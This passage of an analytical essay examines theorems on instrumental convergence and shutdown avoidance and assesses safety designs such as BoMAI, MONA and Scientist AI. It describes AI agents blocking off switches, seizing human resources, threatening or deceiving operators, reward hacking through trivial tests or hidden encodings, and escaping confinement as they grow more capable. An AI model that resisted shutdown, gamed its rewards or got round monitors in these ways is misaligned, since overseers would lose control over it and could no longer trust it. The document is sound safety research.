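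More computing power has a different effect here than on quantilisers and KL-anchored agents. The Scientist AI's training objective has a single best solution, in which every question has one correct probability given the data and the world model. Further training should bring the system closer to that solution and leave it less freedom to choose answers for their effects. With limited computing power the network only approximates the solution, and Bengio and colleagues treat the resulting errors as an important open research problem. Predictions can also influence what they predict, as a published election forecast might. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in a world where the system does not exist or has no effect on events.

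A predictor can still become part of a retargetable system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have another program carry out the answers. The combined system takes a goal and produces actions that serve it. Replacing "cherry" with "shutdown" in the question changes the behaviour to match, so Theorem 3.6 can apply to the combination even though it doesn't apply to the predictor. A more accurate predictor would make the combination a better agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers and withhold those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. They add that technical measures are not enough on their own, and also call for regulation and international treaties.

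## The assumption that survival offers a larger copy of what shutdown offers

Line 2 of the swap proof requires an environment in which the options open to an agent that avoids shutdown include a relabelled copy of the options open to an agent that accepts it. The copy must also match in timing and probabilities, so a surviving agent can have thousands of possible futures in an environment that still fails the condition. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries behind Proposition 6.9 "hard-to-satisfy" and expect Theorem 6.13, which ignores timing, to apply more widely.

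### Actions that the agent can undo

Suppose the left-hand path in the three-outcome example leads to a pause instead of shutdown. The agent waits there for one step, earns nothing and returns to the fork. An agent that maximises its average reward has no reason to avoid going left, because it can still reach the better fruit afterwards and the delay does not change its average. An agent with γ = 0.99 reaches the fruit two steps late if it goes left, and so loses about 2 per cent of the fruit's value.

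The pause also reduces the agent's POWER very little. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and every reward lies between b and c, then their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.1, compared with the gap of about 3.3 between the junction and permanent shutdown.

Proposition 6.9's result about POWER does not apply in such a case, because the agent can return to the fork. Its result about optimality can also fail if the agent has a third action. The agent can undo the first action and then take the third, so the states that follow the third action also count as states that follow the first, and the swap may change the third action's value.

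A system that its operators suspend and restart therefore has less to lose than one they delete, provided it can count on the restart. If the operators might not restart it, the pause could become a permanent shutdown. If they change its goal during the pause, the restarted system may not pursue the fruit that the original wanted.

A more powerful state can also be a detour for most goals because the same outcome can be reached by more than one route, as in the counterexample described earlier. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post, compares this to attending trade school before college. Permanent shutdown is a simpler case because it leads to no other state.

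### Cycles and chance

Delays don't matter in Theorem 6.13, but the long-run shares of time must still match. Suppose the player can survive only by running back and forth between the cherry and the apple forever, spending half his time at each. No relabelling turns one state visited all the time into two states each visited half the time, so the copy condition fails. For an average-reward agent, the value of survival is the average of the two fruits' rewards.

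Chance can have the same effect. Suppose the player can stop at a fruit but has poor control, so he reaches the fruit he aims for with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45. Survival now offers two gambles, and no relabelling turns a guaranteed outcome into a gamble. The table gives the number of arrangements, out of six, in which survival is strictly better than shutdown when the highest utility is 10, the lowest is 0, and the middle one varies.

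| If the player survives | Middle utility 4 | Middle utility 5 | Middle utility 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He picks a fruit and keeps it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| He alternates between the fruits forever | 4 | 2, with 2 ties | 2 |
| He gets the fruit he aims for with probability 0.55 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The difference comes from the two arrangements in which shutdown has the middle utility. If shutdown is worth 6 and the fruits are worth 10 and 0, alternating is worth 5 and aiming for the better fruit is worth 5.5, so shutdown is best. If shutdown is worth 4 instead, survival is best. A claim about "most" reward functions has to hold in every orbit, so in the second and third rows we can't say that most reward functions favor survival or that most favor shutdown.

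Small irregularities do less damage than this suggests. If the player gets the fruit he aims for 99 times in 100, shutdown wins a majority only in orbits where the middle utility is above 9.9. The theorem still fails, because it allows no exceptions, but its conclusion holds for nearly all orbits. Some irregularities don't affect the count. If each route to a fruit carries a one-in-ten risk of shutdown, survival no longer guarantees any one outcome, so the copy condition fails. The player still goes right in the same four arrangements, because the risk only adds a chance of shutdown, which he would have got anyway by going left.

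Turner and colleagues write that their theorems "apply to stochastic environments", where chance affects outcomes. They concede that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" options to future work. A critic on an online forum went further, claiming that the theorems generally do not apply to stochastic environments. The critic also claimed that the theorems may fail if the environment contains cycles other than terminal states, and that they do not apply where the agent can take a reversible action or where only the less powerful action leads to a cycle of a given length.

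The critic is right about the last point, and the alternating player is an example of it. The other points are too broad when applied to shutdown. Corollary 6.14 allows cycles, reversible actions and chance, as long as the agent can be sure of eventually settling in some single state other than shutdown. Random delays don't prevent this, since a robot whose wheels slip half the time will still get through a door eventually, with probability 1. An agent can't be sure of settling in a particular state if its destination is random, and few agents outside a simulation can be certain where they will end up. The paper's statement about stochastic environments is correct, but readers can learn little from it about how much the randomness matters.

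### What the agent does not know

The theorems also assume that the agent knows its current state and how the environment works. Turner and colleagues caution that most real tasks are only partially observable, and Turner and Tadepalli give the same limitation as a reason for their later work on other kinds of decision-maker. An agent's ignorance can change the count just as chance does. If the two fruits are behind identical doors, the player at the junction gets each with probability one-half, so the second row of the table applies even though nothing in the maze is random.

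An appendix to the 2021 paper gives an extreme case. An agent can go left, where it can easily reach two terminal states, or right, where it can reach three. But two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, so an agent that tries actions at random will practically never reach them. POWER is higher on the right, yet such an agent has more control over its future on the left.

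Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which averages over what the agent can achieve with the best policy it knows. By this measure, an agent's power can grow as it learns, even though the environment stays the same. If each terminal state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it can reach the three easy terminal states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five.

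The agent may not stay ignorant, because it usually has a reason to learn what its options are. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), points out that an agent never loses options by gaining information if it gives nothing up to get it, since it can ignore what it learns and act as it would have before. If the player can look behind the doors first, survival is again best in four arrangements. A design that depends on an agent not knowing its options therefore gives the agent a reason to investigate, unless the drawbacks of investigating outweigh the value of the knowledge.

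### Options that no measure of power ranks

Tarsney also shows that the dependence on the middle utility is part of a general problem. He uses finite decision trees instead of MDPs, with at least three possible outcomes and an agent that maximises expected utility. At each position, the agent's options are a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over the outcomes. He draws the agent's utilities at random, assuming only that the draw treats all outcomes alike, doesn't rule out any range of utilities, and has zero probability of giving every outcome the same utility.

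He then compares four ways of saying that position A gives more power than position B:

| A gives more power than B if | A random agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A's lotteries include all of B's, and others | with probability above one-half, but not always 1 |
| B's lotteries all lie inside A's with room to spare in every direction | with probability 1 |
| A's lotteries include a relabelled copy of B's, and others | with probability at least one-half, and sometimes exactly one-half |
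| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies inside A's with room to spare in every direction | with probability above one-half, but not always 1 |

The definition in the third row closely resembles the copy condition. The first row needs no relabelling and supports a simpler argument for survival. If a surviving agent can produce whatever would have followed its shutdown by doing nothing, then its options include shutdown's outcome. Suppose the junction in the example has a third exit, leading to shutdown. Going right is then at least as good as going left in all six arrangements, and strictly better in four. Cycles and chance can reduce the number of arrangements in which going right is strictly better, but it remains at least as good in all six because the agent can always take the third exit. Tarsney admits that it is somewhat idealised to assume that doing nothing has the same consequences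 as being dead.

None of these definitions ranks every pair of positions, and he proves that no definition can do so and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. His counterexample has three outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it give an outcome of its choice a probability of 3/5 and leaves each of the others with 1/5. For an agent with utilities 10, 5 and 0, the first action has an expected utility of 7.5 and the second has 7. If the 5 becomes a 2, the second action is better, with 6.4 compared to 6.

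An agent that finds most outcomes good mainly wants to avoid the worst one, while an agent that finds most outcomes bad wants a better chance of the best one. These are different kinds of power, and we cannot say which is greater without knowing something about the agents' goals.

This uncertainty matters less if an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Complete control would be worth 10 in every arrangement of the example, and nearly complete control would be worth nearly as much. He expects instrumental convergence to be a better predictor of behaviour for agents with a good chance of such control than for agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and may mean giving up attractive alternatives.

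Whether an agent should try to gain control also depends on its chance of success. If success is worth 10, failure is worth 0, and not trying is worth 5, the agent should try only if its chance of success is above one-half. Tarsney's result makes the details of the environment less important when control is very valuable, but it doesn't establish that any AI system will be in a position to gain control.

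### Dreamland

Corollary 6.14 treats shutdown as a single state, although the world keeps changing after someone switches a machine off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced that state with a large network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by staying out, and Proposition 6.9 then favours entering.

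Suppose the left-hand path in the three-outcome example leads to a lobby with exits to three harmless terminal states. There are now five outcomes, and five different utilities can be assigned to them in 120 ways. Each outcome is best equally often, so a harmless state is best in 72 arrangements (3/5 of them) and a fruit is best in 48. The lobby also puts the harmless states as far from the fork as the fruits are, so Proposition 6.9 applies exactly, which it didn't in the original example. With a hundred harmless states, a harmless state would be best in 100 of every 102 arrangements.

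Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then teaching AI systems about Dreamland is an easy solution to the threat they identified. If they object that a sophisticated agent would find the harmless states much alike and value them similarly, they abandon the kind of counting that led them to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

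On the first horn, they could reply that the solution is harder than it sounds. If the agent can also enter Dreamland later, through a door at the junction, then going right keeps all five outcomes open. Going right is then at least as good as going left in all 120 arrangements and strictly better in 48. The solution therefore requires that the agent can't enter Dreamland later. Dreamland must also be larger than anything the agent could build. If its contents are harmless computations, an agent with enough computers outside could run the same computations and still have everything else the outside world offers.

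The second horn allows a better reply. An agent has a reason to value the harmless states equally that doesn't apply to the states outside, because few goals depend on which sheep it is counting, while many depend on whether a parcel arrives or a patient recovers. If the three harmless states must have the same utility, the example again has three distinguishable outcomes, and survival is best in four of the six arrangements. One can therefore reject Dreamland and still argue by counting, as long as one counts only the differences that matter to the agent's goals.

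But this reply needs a premise about what the agent's goals can register, and Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't provide one. The theorem takes the list of states as given. Filan's version of Pac-Man, where every way of finishing shows the same screen, reduces the number of survival outcomes without changing anything that most players would care about, and Dreamland increases the number of shutdown outcomes in the same way. (Thorstad also has a separate objection to drawing conclusions from reshuffled goals, which would stand even if everyone agreed on the list.)

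### One agent among people

An MDP contains only one agent. Other people are part of the transition function, which fixes the probability of each thing they might do, given the state and the agent's action. They have no goals in the model and cannot respond to the agent's policy as a whole, for example by refusing to deploy a system they expect to resist shutdown. A theorem about such a model can show that the agent tends to keep its own options open, but not that it takes options away from anyone else.

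Thorstad calls the step from shutdown avoidance to power seeking "premise shifting". The argument that AI systems might seize power needs the premise that many of them would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The claim that they would tend to avoid shutdown is different. It helps to answer people who say that we could switch off a hostile system, but it doesn't explain why the system would be hostile.

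Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. One is that an agent that values its options will take as many resources as it can. He replies, citing Gallow, that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also value its options without valuing them above everything else. Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The other is that agents seek POWER, and that power is dangerous. But POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of goals, and an agent that wants to help humanity or save the whales has a reason to seek it too.

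Tarsney adds that power, in his sense, isn't always something people compete for. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the others. Competition begins when people want different things and won't give way.

If people want to switch a system off and it prevents them, they lose an option because the system kept one. That loss would be serious, but much smaller than permanent disempowerment. Any argument that permanent disempowerment would follow must include how much an agent would need to control to stay switched on and how far people would go to switch it off, and the theorems don't cover either.

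Turner and colleagues cite experiments that do include a second player. These are games between an agent and a human that use empowerment, a measure of how much a player's actions can influence what that player later observes. Agents that minimised the human's empowerment behaved like adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful. Because the agents' objectives explicitly included the human's options, the experiments don't show what an agent with an unrelated goal would do to those options.

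### A theorem about taking resources

An older theorem does deal with a part of the world where people might live, and it needs no copy condition. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), and Thorstad (2024) sets out the model in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model divides the universe into regions. At each of a finite number of time steps, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each region. Resources spent in one region may yield new resources, which the agent can use in any region at the next step. The agent's total utility is the undiscounted sum of its utilities across all regions and steps.

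A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that always returns at least the resources the agent put in, and sometimes returns more. Suppose that the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region. If it can feasibly add a cheap lunch there to an optimal strategy, the resulting strategy is also optimal. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region, though not necessarily through that cheap lunch.

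The third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, but only up to a limit c, the largest difference that the region's state can make to its utility. Let U₀ be the utility of the best strategy that extracts nothing from the region, and let U₁ be the utility of the same strategy with the cheap lunch added. Then

if U₁ > U₀ + c, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

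The swap proof compares many goals in one environment and counts how many favour each action. This proof compares strategies for a single goal, so its conclusion holds for every agent that meets the conditions, not just most of them. Instead of symmetry, it requires resources that the agent can carry from one region to another.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorem with a universe made of bits, each of which is unspent, spent or disordered. The agent can burn an unspent bit anywhere, which disorders it and releases one unit of energy, and use that energy to restore a spent bit anywhere else. The agent values unspent bits, but weights them differently in each region. Suppose that people live in a region with 100 unspent bits and a weight of 0.5, and that another region has 100 spent bits and a weight of 1. If the agent burns every bit in the first region to restore those in the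 second, it loses 50 units of utility at each later step and gains 100, so it burns them all.

The theorems do not apply if the agent cannot move resources between regions, or if extracting them is not worthwhile, perhaps because people defend them. They also do not apply if the agent values the human region more than what it could gain elsewhere. Thorstad thinks that designers could easily give this region a large weight, in which case the agent would move readily available resources into it. He also suggests changing the form of the agent's utility, for example by capping it or by adding moral constraints that no gain can outweigh.

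Benson-Tilsen and Soares had anticipated part of this. In their example, even an agent that gives the human region a large weight sets many of the bits there to its preferred value and burns the rest. A large weight therefore protects people only if the agent values roughly what they value about their region. Thorstad's other complaint is that the result is unsurprising, since everyone already knew that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. That is fair, but it is easier to judge whether an agent could gain from taking people's resources than whether two sets of visit distributions match.

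### Proposals that change the environment

Designers can break the copy condition by adding to what stopping offers or by restricting what the agent can do if it carries on. They can add to stopping with a pause that the agent can count on returning from, or with something like Dreamland. If they instead restrict the agent by putting a wall across the path to the apple, it can choose only between shutdown and the cherry, and each is the better option in three of the six arrangements. Blocking the cherry as well would leave nothing to gain by going right, but it would also leave the agent with nothing useful to do.

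Whether such measures last depends on the agent's model of the world, because a planning agent compares the options it believes it has. If a system has no network connection, learning more about its situation will only confirm this. But if it has a connection the designers forgot, or can persuade a user to run a program for it, a better model of the world adds options the designers never counted. The agent in the appendix to the 2021 paper gained options in the same way when it learned to reach five terminal states instead of three. Restrictions that hold only because the agent hasn't found a way round them weaken as it becomes more capable.

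A good world model would also undermine Dreamland. An agent that understands its situation would know that Dreamland runs on computers in a building and that someone outside could cut the power. If it valued what it could do in Dreamland, it would have a reason to secure the building before it went in, which is the problem the designers hoped to avoid. A promise to restart a suspended system has a similar weakness, because its effect depends on whether the agent expects people to keep it.

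Thorstad proposes that the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and consider only actions for which that probability meets a threshold. This restriction might improve as the agent becomes more knowledgeable and capable, because it could make better estimates and would be less likely to miss a dangerous action. However, the threshold applies to one action at a time, and a series of acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable result. The agent would also have to keep applying the rule to itself after it became able to remove it.

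Other designs confine an agent to a sealed environment for a short episode. They restrict its actions too, but they rely mainly on the agent not caring what happens after the episode ends.

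## The assumption that the agent looks far ahead

Any benefit from keeping an option open comes later, so only an agent that gives weight to later rewards has a reason to do it. Turner and colleagues proved some of their results for every discount rate γ, and others only for γ = 1, where later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

| Result | What it compares | Discount rates | What the favoured side must contain |
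|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | The POWER of two states | Every γ from 0 to 1 | A relabelled copy of the other state's undominated visit distributions |
| Proposition 6.9 | Two actions, by POWER and by how often each is optimal | Every γ from 0 to 1 | A relabelled copy of the other action's visit distributions |
| Proposition 6.12 | The POWER of two states | γ = 1 | A relabelled copy of the other state's undominated long-run shares of time |
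| Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 | Two sets of destinations, by how often each is optimal | γ = 1 | A relabelled copy of the other set's long-run shares of time |

The argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown rests on Corollary 6.14, so it covers only an agent with unlimited patience. For an agent that discounts future reward even slightly, the argument needs the step-by-step match of Proposition 6.9.

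### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent with γ = 0 compares only the rewards of the states it can enter next. Turner and colleagues consider a fork where each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution. The two neighbouring states are equally likely to have the higher reward, so each direction is optimal equally often, however many options lie beyond it. Proposition 6.9 still holds at γ = 0, because an even split counts as "most", but it no longer implies a tendency towards either direction.

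An agent that values only its next reward (γ = 0) has no reason to preserve later options, but it may still resist shutdown. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it is running and 0 for each step it is off, and that it can block its off switch with a single action. If someone is about to press the switch, the robot blocks it, because it then receives 1 instead of 0 at the next step.

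### Discounting the three-outcome example

Suppose that shutdown pays its utility at step 1 and at every step afterwards, while each fruit is further away and pays from step 10. The states on the way pay nothing, and only the utilities of the three outcomes are reshuffled. If shutdown has utility a and the better fruit has utility b, then

value of going left = a × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = a × γ / (1 − γ)

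value of going right = b × (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + …) = b × γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ)

The agent goes right when b × γ⁹ > a. At γ = 0.9, γ⁹ is about 0.39, so a fruit worth 10 counts for only 3.9. Shutdown is then better whenever it is worth 10 or 5, which is the case in four of the six arrangements. A fruit worth 10 outweighs a shutdown worth 5 only if γ⁹ exceeds one-half, which requires γ above about 0.926. Above that value, survival is again better in four of the six arrangements.

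The count can reverse because the delay breaks the copy condition. At γ = 0.9, the agent's discounted time in its final state is 9 for shutdown and about 3.5 for the cherry. The ratio of these times approaches 1 only as γ approaches 1.

The 0.926 threshold depends on the utilities, and rises to about 0.988 if the middle utility is 9 instead of 5. For any γ below 1, some orbit has a middle utility so close to the highest that shutdown is optimal in four arrangements. So in this environment, the claim that most reward functions favour survival is strictly true only at γ = 1. For a patient agent, it fails only in orbits where the two best outcomes have nearly equal utility.

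Discounting can also favour survival. If the utilities are −6, −8 and −10, all six arrangements favour survival at γ = 0.9, because a bad outcome counts for less when the agent delays it by nine steps.

Designers could give an agent a low discount rate as a safety measure, but this protection depends on how long the agent takes to reach the alternatives. At γ = 0.9, a player who finds a route of seven steps or fewer to the fruits again favours survival in four arrangements. More capable agents tend to find quicker routes. A low discount rate also makes the agent less useful, since it gives up a fruit worth 10 for a shutdown worth 5.

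### Whether shutdown pays once or for ever

In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent in a terminal state receives that state's reward at every later step. In a theorem about trained agents, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár instead assume that the agent receives the reward for shutdown once and no reward after that.

Suppose that shutdown gives a positive reward r once, at step 1, and that the agent can instead reach a survival state at step 2 and stay there, receiving r at every step. Shutdown is worth rγ and survival is worth rγ²/(1 − γ), so survival is worth more when γ exceeds 0.5. If the agent reaches the survival state only at step 10, survival is worth more when γ⁹ > 1 − γ, which means γ above about 0.824. If shutdown gave r at every step from step 1 onward, survival would not be worth more in either case at any γ below 1, because its rewards would be the same but start later.

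The convention makes a large difference to the three-outcome example. The table shows how many arrangements favour survival when shutdown comes at step 1 and the fruits come at step 10.

| γ | Shutdown pays for ever | Shutdown pays once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.9 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

At γ = 0.9, the same agent in the same maze favours shutdown in four arrangements if reward continues for ever after shutdown, and in none if shutdown gives reward at most once. Either convention can be reasonable, depending on the agent's goal. If the goal concerns the world, such as keeping a forest standing, it can still be met after the agent is off, so reward should continue for ever. If the agent cares about a reward signal that stops when the machine does, shutdown should give reward at most once.

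The results for one-time rewards also require nonnegative rewards. An agent that gets a reward of -1 for every step it stays on has a reason to seek shutdown, because shutdown ends the losses.

### A boxed agent that plans for one episode

A discount rate only makes later rewards count for less, while a fixed cut-off removes every reward that comes after it. If the player in the example cares only about the first five steps, neither fruit can give him any reward in time, so swapping their utilities doesn't change his choice. He goes left in the four arrangements where shutdown is worth something and is indifferent in the other two.

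Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine such a cut-off with physical confinement. They call their agent BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and present it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. It works as follows:

1. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1.
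2. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for the remaining steps.
3. At the start of each episode, the agent selects the model of the world that its experience so far makes most probable. It then plans to maximise its total reward for that episode alone.
4. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that the agent can learn from them. This happens more often when the agent expects to learn more, and its probability falls towards zero.

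The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then the operator has given all the reward the agent was planning for, so power outside the room cannot increase it. The agent still has an incentive to keep the operator from opening the door early, because it would lose the rest of the episode's reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent might seek power inside the room.

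This argument assumes that the agent understands its own situation. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator awarded. The two beliefs lead to the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the first belief, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process, after the operator leaves, that later alters the stored number.

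To fix this, they bias the agent towards models in which the outside world doesn't change during an episode. If a model needs ℓ cells of memory to compute what happens within an episode, its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 (and is unrelated to the β in KL penalties). A model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more cells, so a small β makes it much less probable.

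They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their safety result, Theorem 5, is that

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0

A separate theorem establishes that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the human mentor would.

Both theorems rest on strong assumptions. The agent must start with some belief in the true model of the world and in the mentor's true way of choosing. This requires a vast range of hypotheses, which makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice. The safety theorem also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin and comes from a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, where, among agents that did well, those for larger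 environments used more memory. Finally, the room must not leak information, and no one may tamper with the computer.

The theorem gives no time by which the agent becomes safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. The agent never sees the outside world directly, so they expect it to learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans out there. A successor paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), reaches the same conclusion with the same gap.

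The operator is another weak point. The agent gains from a convincing answer whether or not it is correct, and it could threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that people can learn from a wrong answer, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They think a threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room. That reply works if the operator realises he is carrying out the agent's plan, but it is less reassuring if he doesn't, since an answer he acts on in good faith also affects the world.

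### Myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval

BoMAI's cut-off comes at the end of an episode. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) moves it to the end of a single step. The paper's training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, could run on existing systems. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, using two or more steps that would not be enough individually.

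In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces an action partly for the rewards that come later. MONA replaces this with the following procedure:

1. The agent takes an action in its current state.
2. An overseer judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. The training process adds this approval to any immediate reward for the step.
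4. It adjusts the agent to increase that sum, and nothing that happens at later steps affects how strongly it reinforces the action.

As an equation, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

which is ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 0 and an extra term. Any foresight in the training signal has to come from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues express the benefit as a theorem about control incentives, where an agent has an incentive to control something if doing so could increase what it is optimising. When it acts at step i, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

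They compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

| Environment | What the agent should do | What ordinary training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Correct but trivial tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem |
| Loan application | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone |
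| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | A box in front of the camera, so that the agent could score twice |

The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had two steps per episode. In the programming task, over ten training runs per method, MONA agents scored lower than ordinary agents on the tests they had written but higher on separate, high-quality tests. In the loan task, the correct decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both kinds of agent learned to avoid the penalty. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, ordinary agents performed much worse, while MONA agents performed the same. One ordinary agent had described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than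 for a Welsh one.

Camera Dropbox is a small grid with longer episodes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural network agent, using data that the original team released. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the corresponding figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath did not retrain the agents at full scale, so these figures are not an independent replication.

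All three environments are simple and were designed to reward multi-step hacking. The programming agent was first told to write bad code, so that it had room to improve. The experiments support the claim about incentives, but they do not test shutdown, and two-step episodes leave little scope for long plans.

### What a short horizon costs

A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because its training does not aim to maximise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of the move would not have approved it. MONA can still exceed human performance, which gives it an advantage over imitation, because recognising a good plan is easier than thinking of one.

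Whether the loss matters depends on the quality of the reward. In Go, winning is exactly what the designers want, and a short horizon only makes the player worse. In the programming task the reward was faulty, and the MONA agents were better at the real task. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought developers could handle those systems by monitoring them and correcting the reward, and proposed MONA for later systems whose misbehaviour people could not reliably detect.

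Developers can also lengthen the horizon gradually, by training on the rewards of the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, lengthening the horizon tended to improve performance at first, but then made reward hacking more common. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Developers with a poor overseer would therefore have the most to gain from lengthening it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the remedies for AI agents that work on long tasks. It also reports that these agents commonly fail because developers reward only the final result and don't constrain the steps in between.

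The length of a step matters too. MONA does not prevent an undesired action that earns a high reward by itself, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and prints the stored answers. If an agent can disable its off switch in one step, only the overseer's disapproval deters it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps much shorter than an agent would need to do unacceptable damage, and they admit that this could severely restrict a very capable system.

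### Long-term aims in the overseer's approval

An overseer who cares about later outcomes can bring back the preference for survival. In the three-outcome example, going right at the fork earns no immediate reward. Suppose the overseer gives going right an approval equal to the utility of the better fruit, while going left earns the utility of shutdown. The agent then goes right in four of the six arrangements, the same four in which a far-sighted maximiser does. If the overseer instead adds more than 10 to the reward for going left whenever someone asks for a shutdown, the agent goes left in all six.

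MONA therefore leaves the agent retargetable, but through the overseer's judgement. This is still an improvement on an ordinary agent with the same bonus, which might learn to provoke shutdown requests to collect it, or to prevent them if it could earn more by carrying on. A MONA agent gains nothing from such preparations unless the overseer approves of them at the time, though it has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking.

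The approval also must not depend on the action's actual results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's prediction with a simulation. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the outcome determined the approval. The agent learned to hint at nationality in a way the frozen copy picked up, and the reward hacking returned. If overseers watch the whole episode and score each action by what it led to, they have recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. They may be tempted to, because results are usually easier to judge than plans.

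Heath tried an overseer between these extremes. He trained one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. His best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with ideal approval. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, since the run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat at it either.

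### Memory that joins short episodes

An agent deployed in short episodes can often carry information from one to the next, for example in a file of notes. Memory alone does not make it plan for later episodes. BoMAI uses its full history from past episodes to improve its model of the world, but still plans only for the current episode.

An agent's effective horizon lengthens when someone chooses what to store based on its later results. Suppose an agent works in one-hour episodes and leaves notes for its successors, and its developers keep whichever set of notes produced the best month. This selection optimises over a month rather than an hour, and it could favour notes that help keep the system running. A planning program that divides a year-long goal into hourly tasks has a similar effect, because the program plans over the whole year even though the agent wasn't trained to.

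*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares lasting instructions of this kind with refinement inside a single conversation. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation in one conversation may spoil one answer. But people can read stored text, compare versions and restore an earlier one, which they cannot easily do with a network's weights. That safeguard works only if the text means what it appears to mean, and in the loan experiment, ordinary-looking summaries carried a hidden message from one step to the next.

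### Short-sighted training and far-sighted goals

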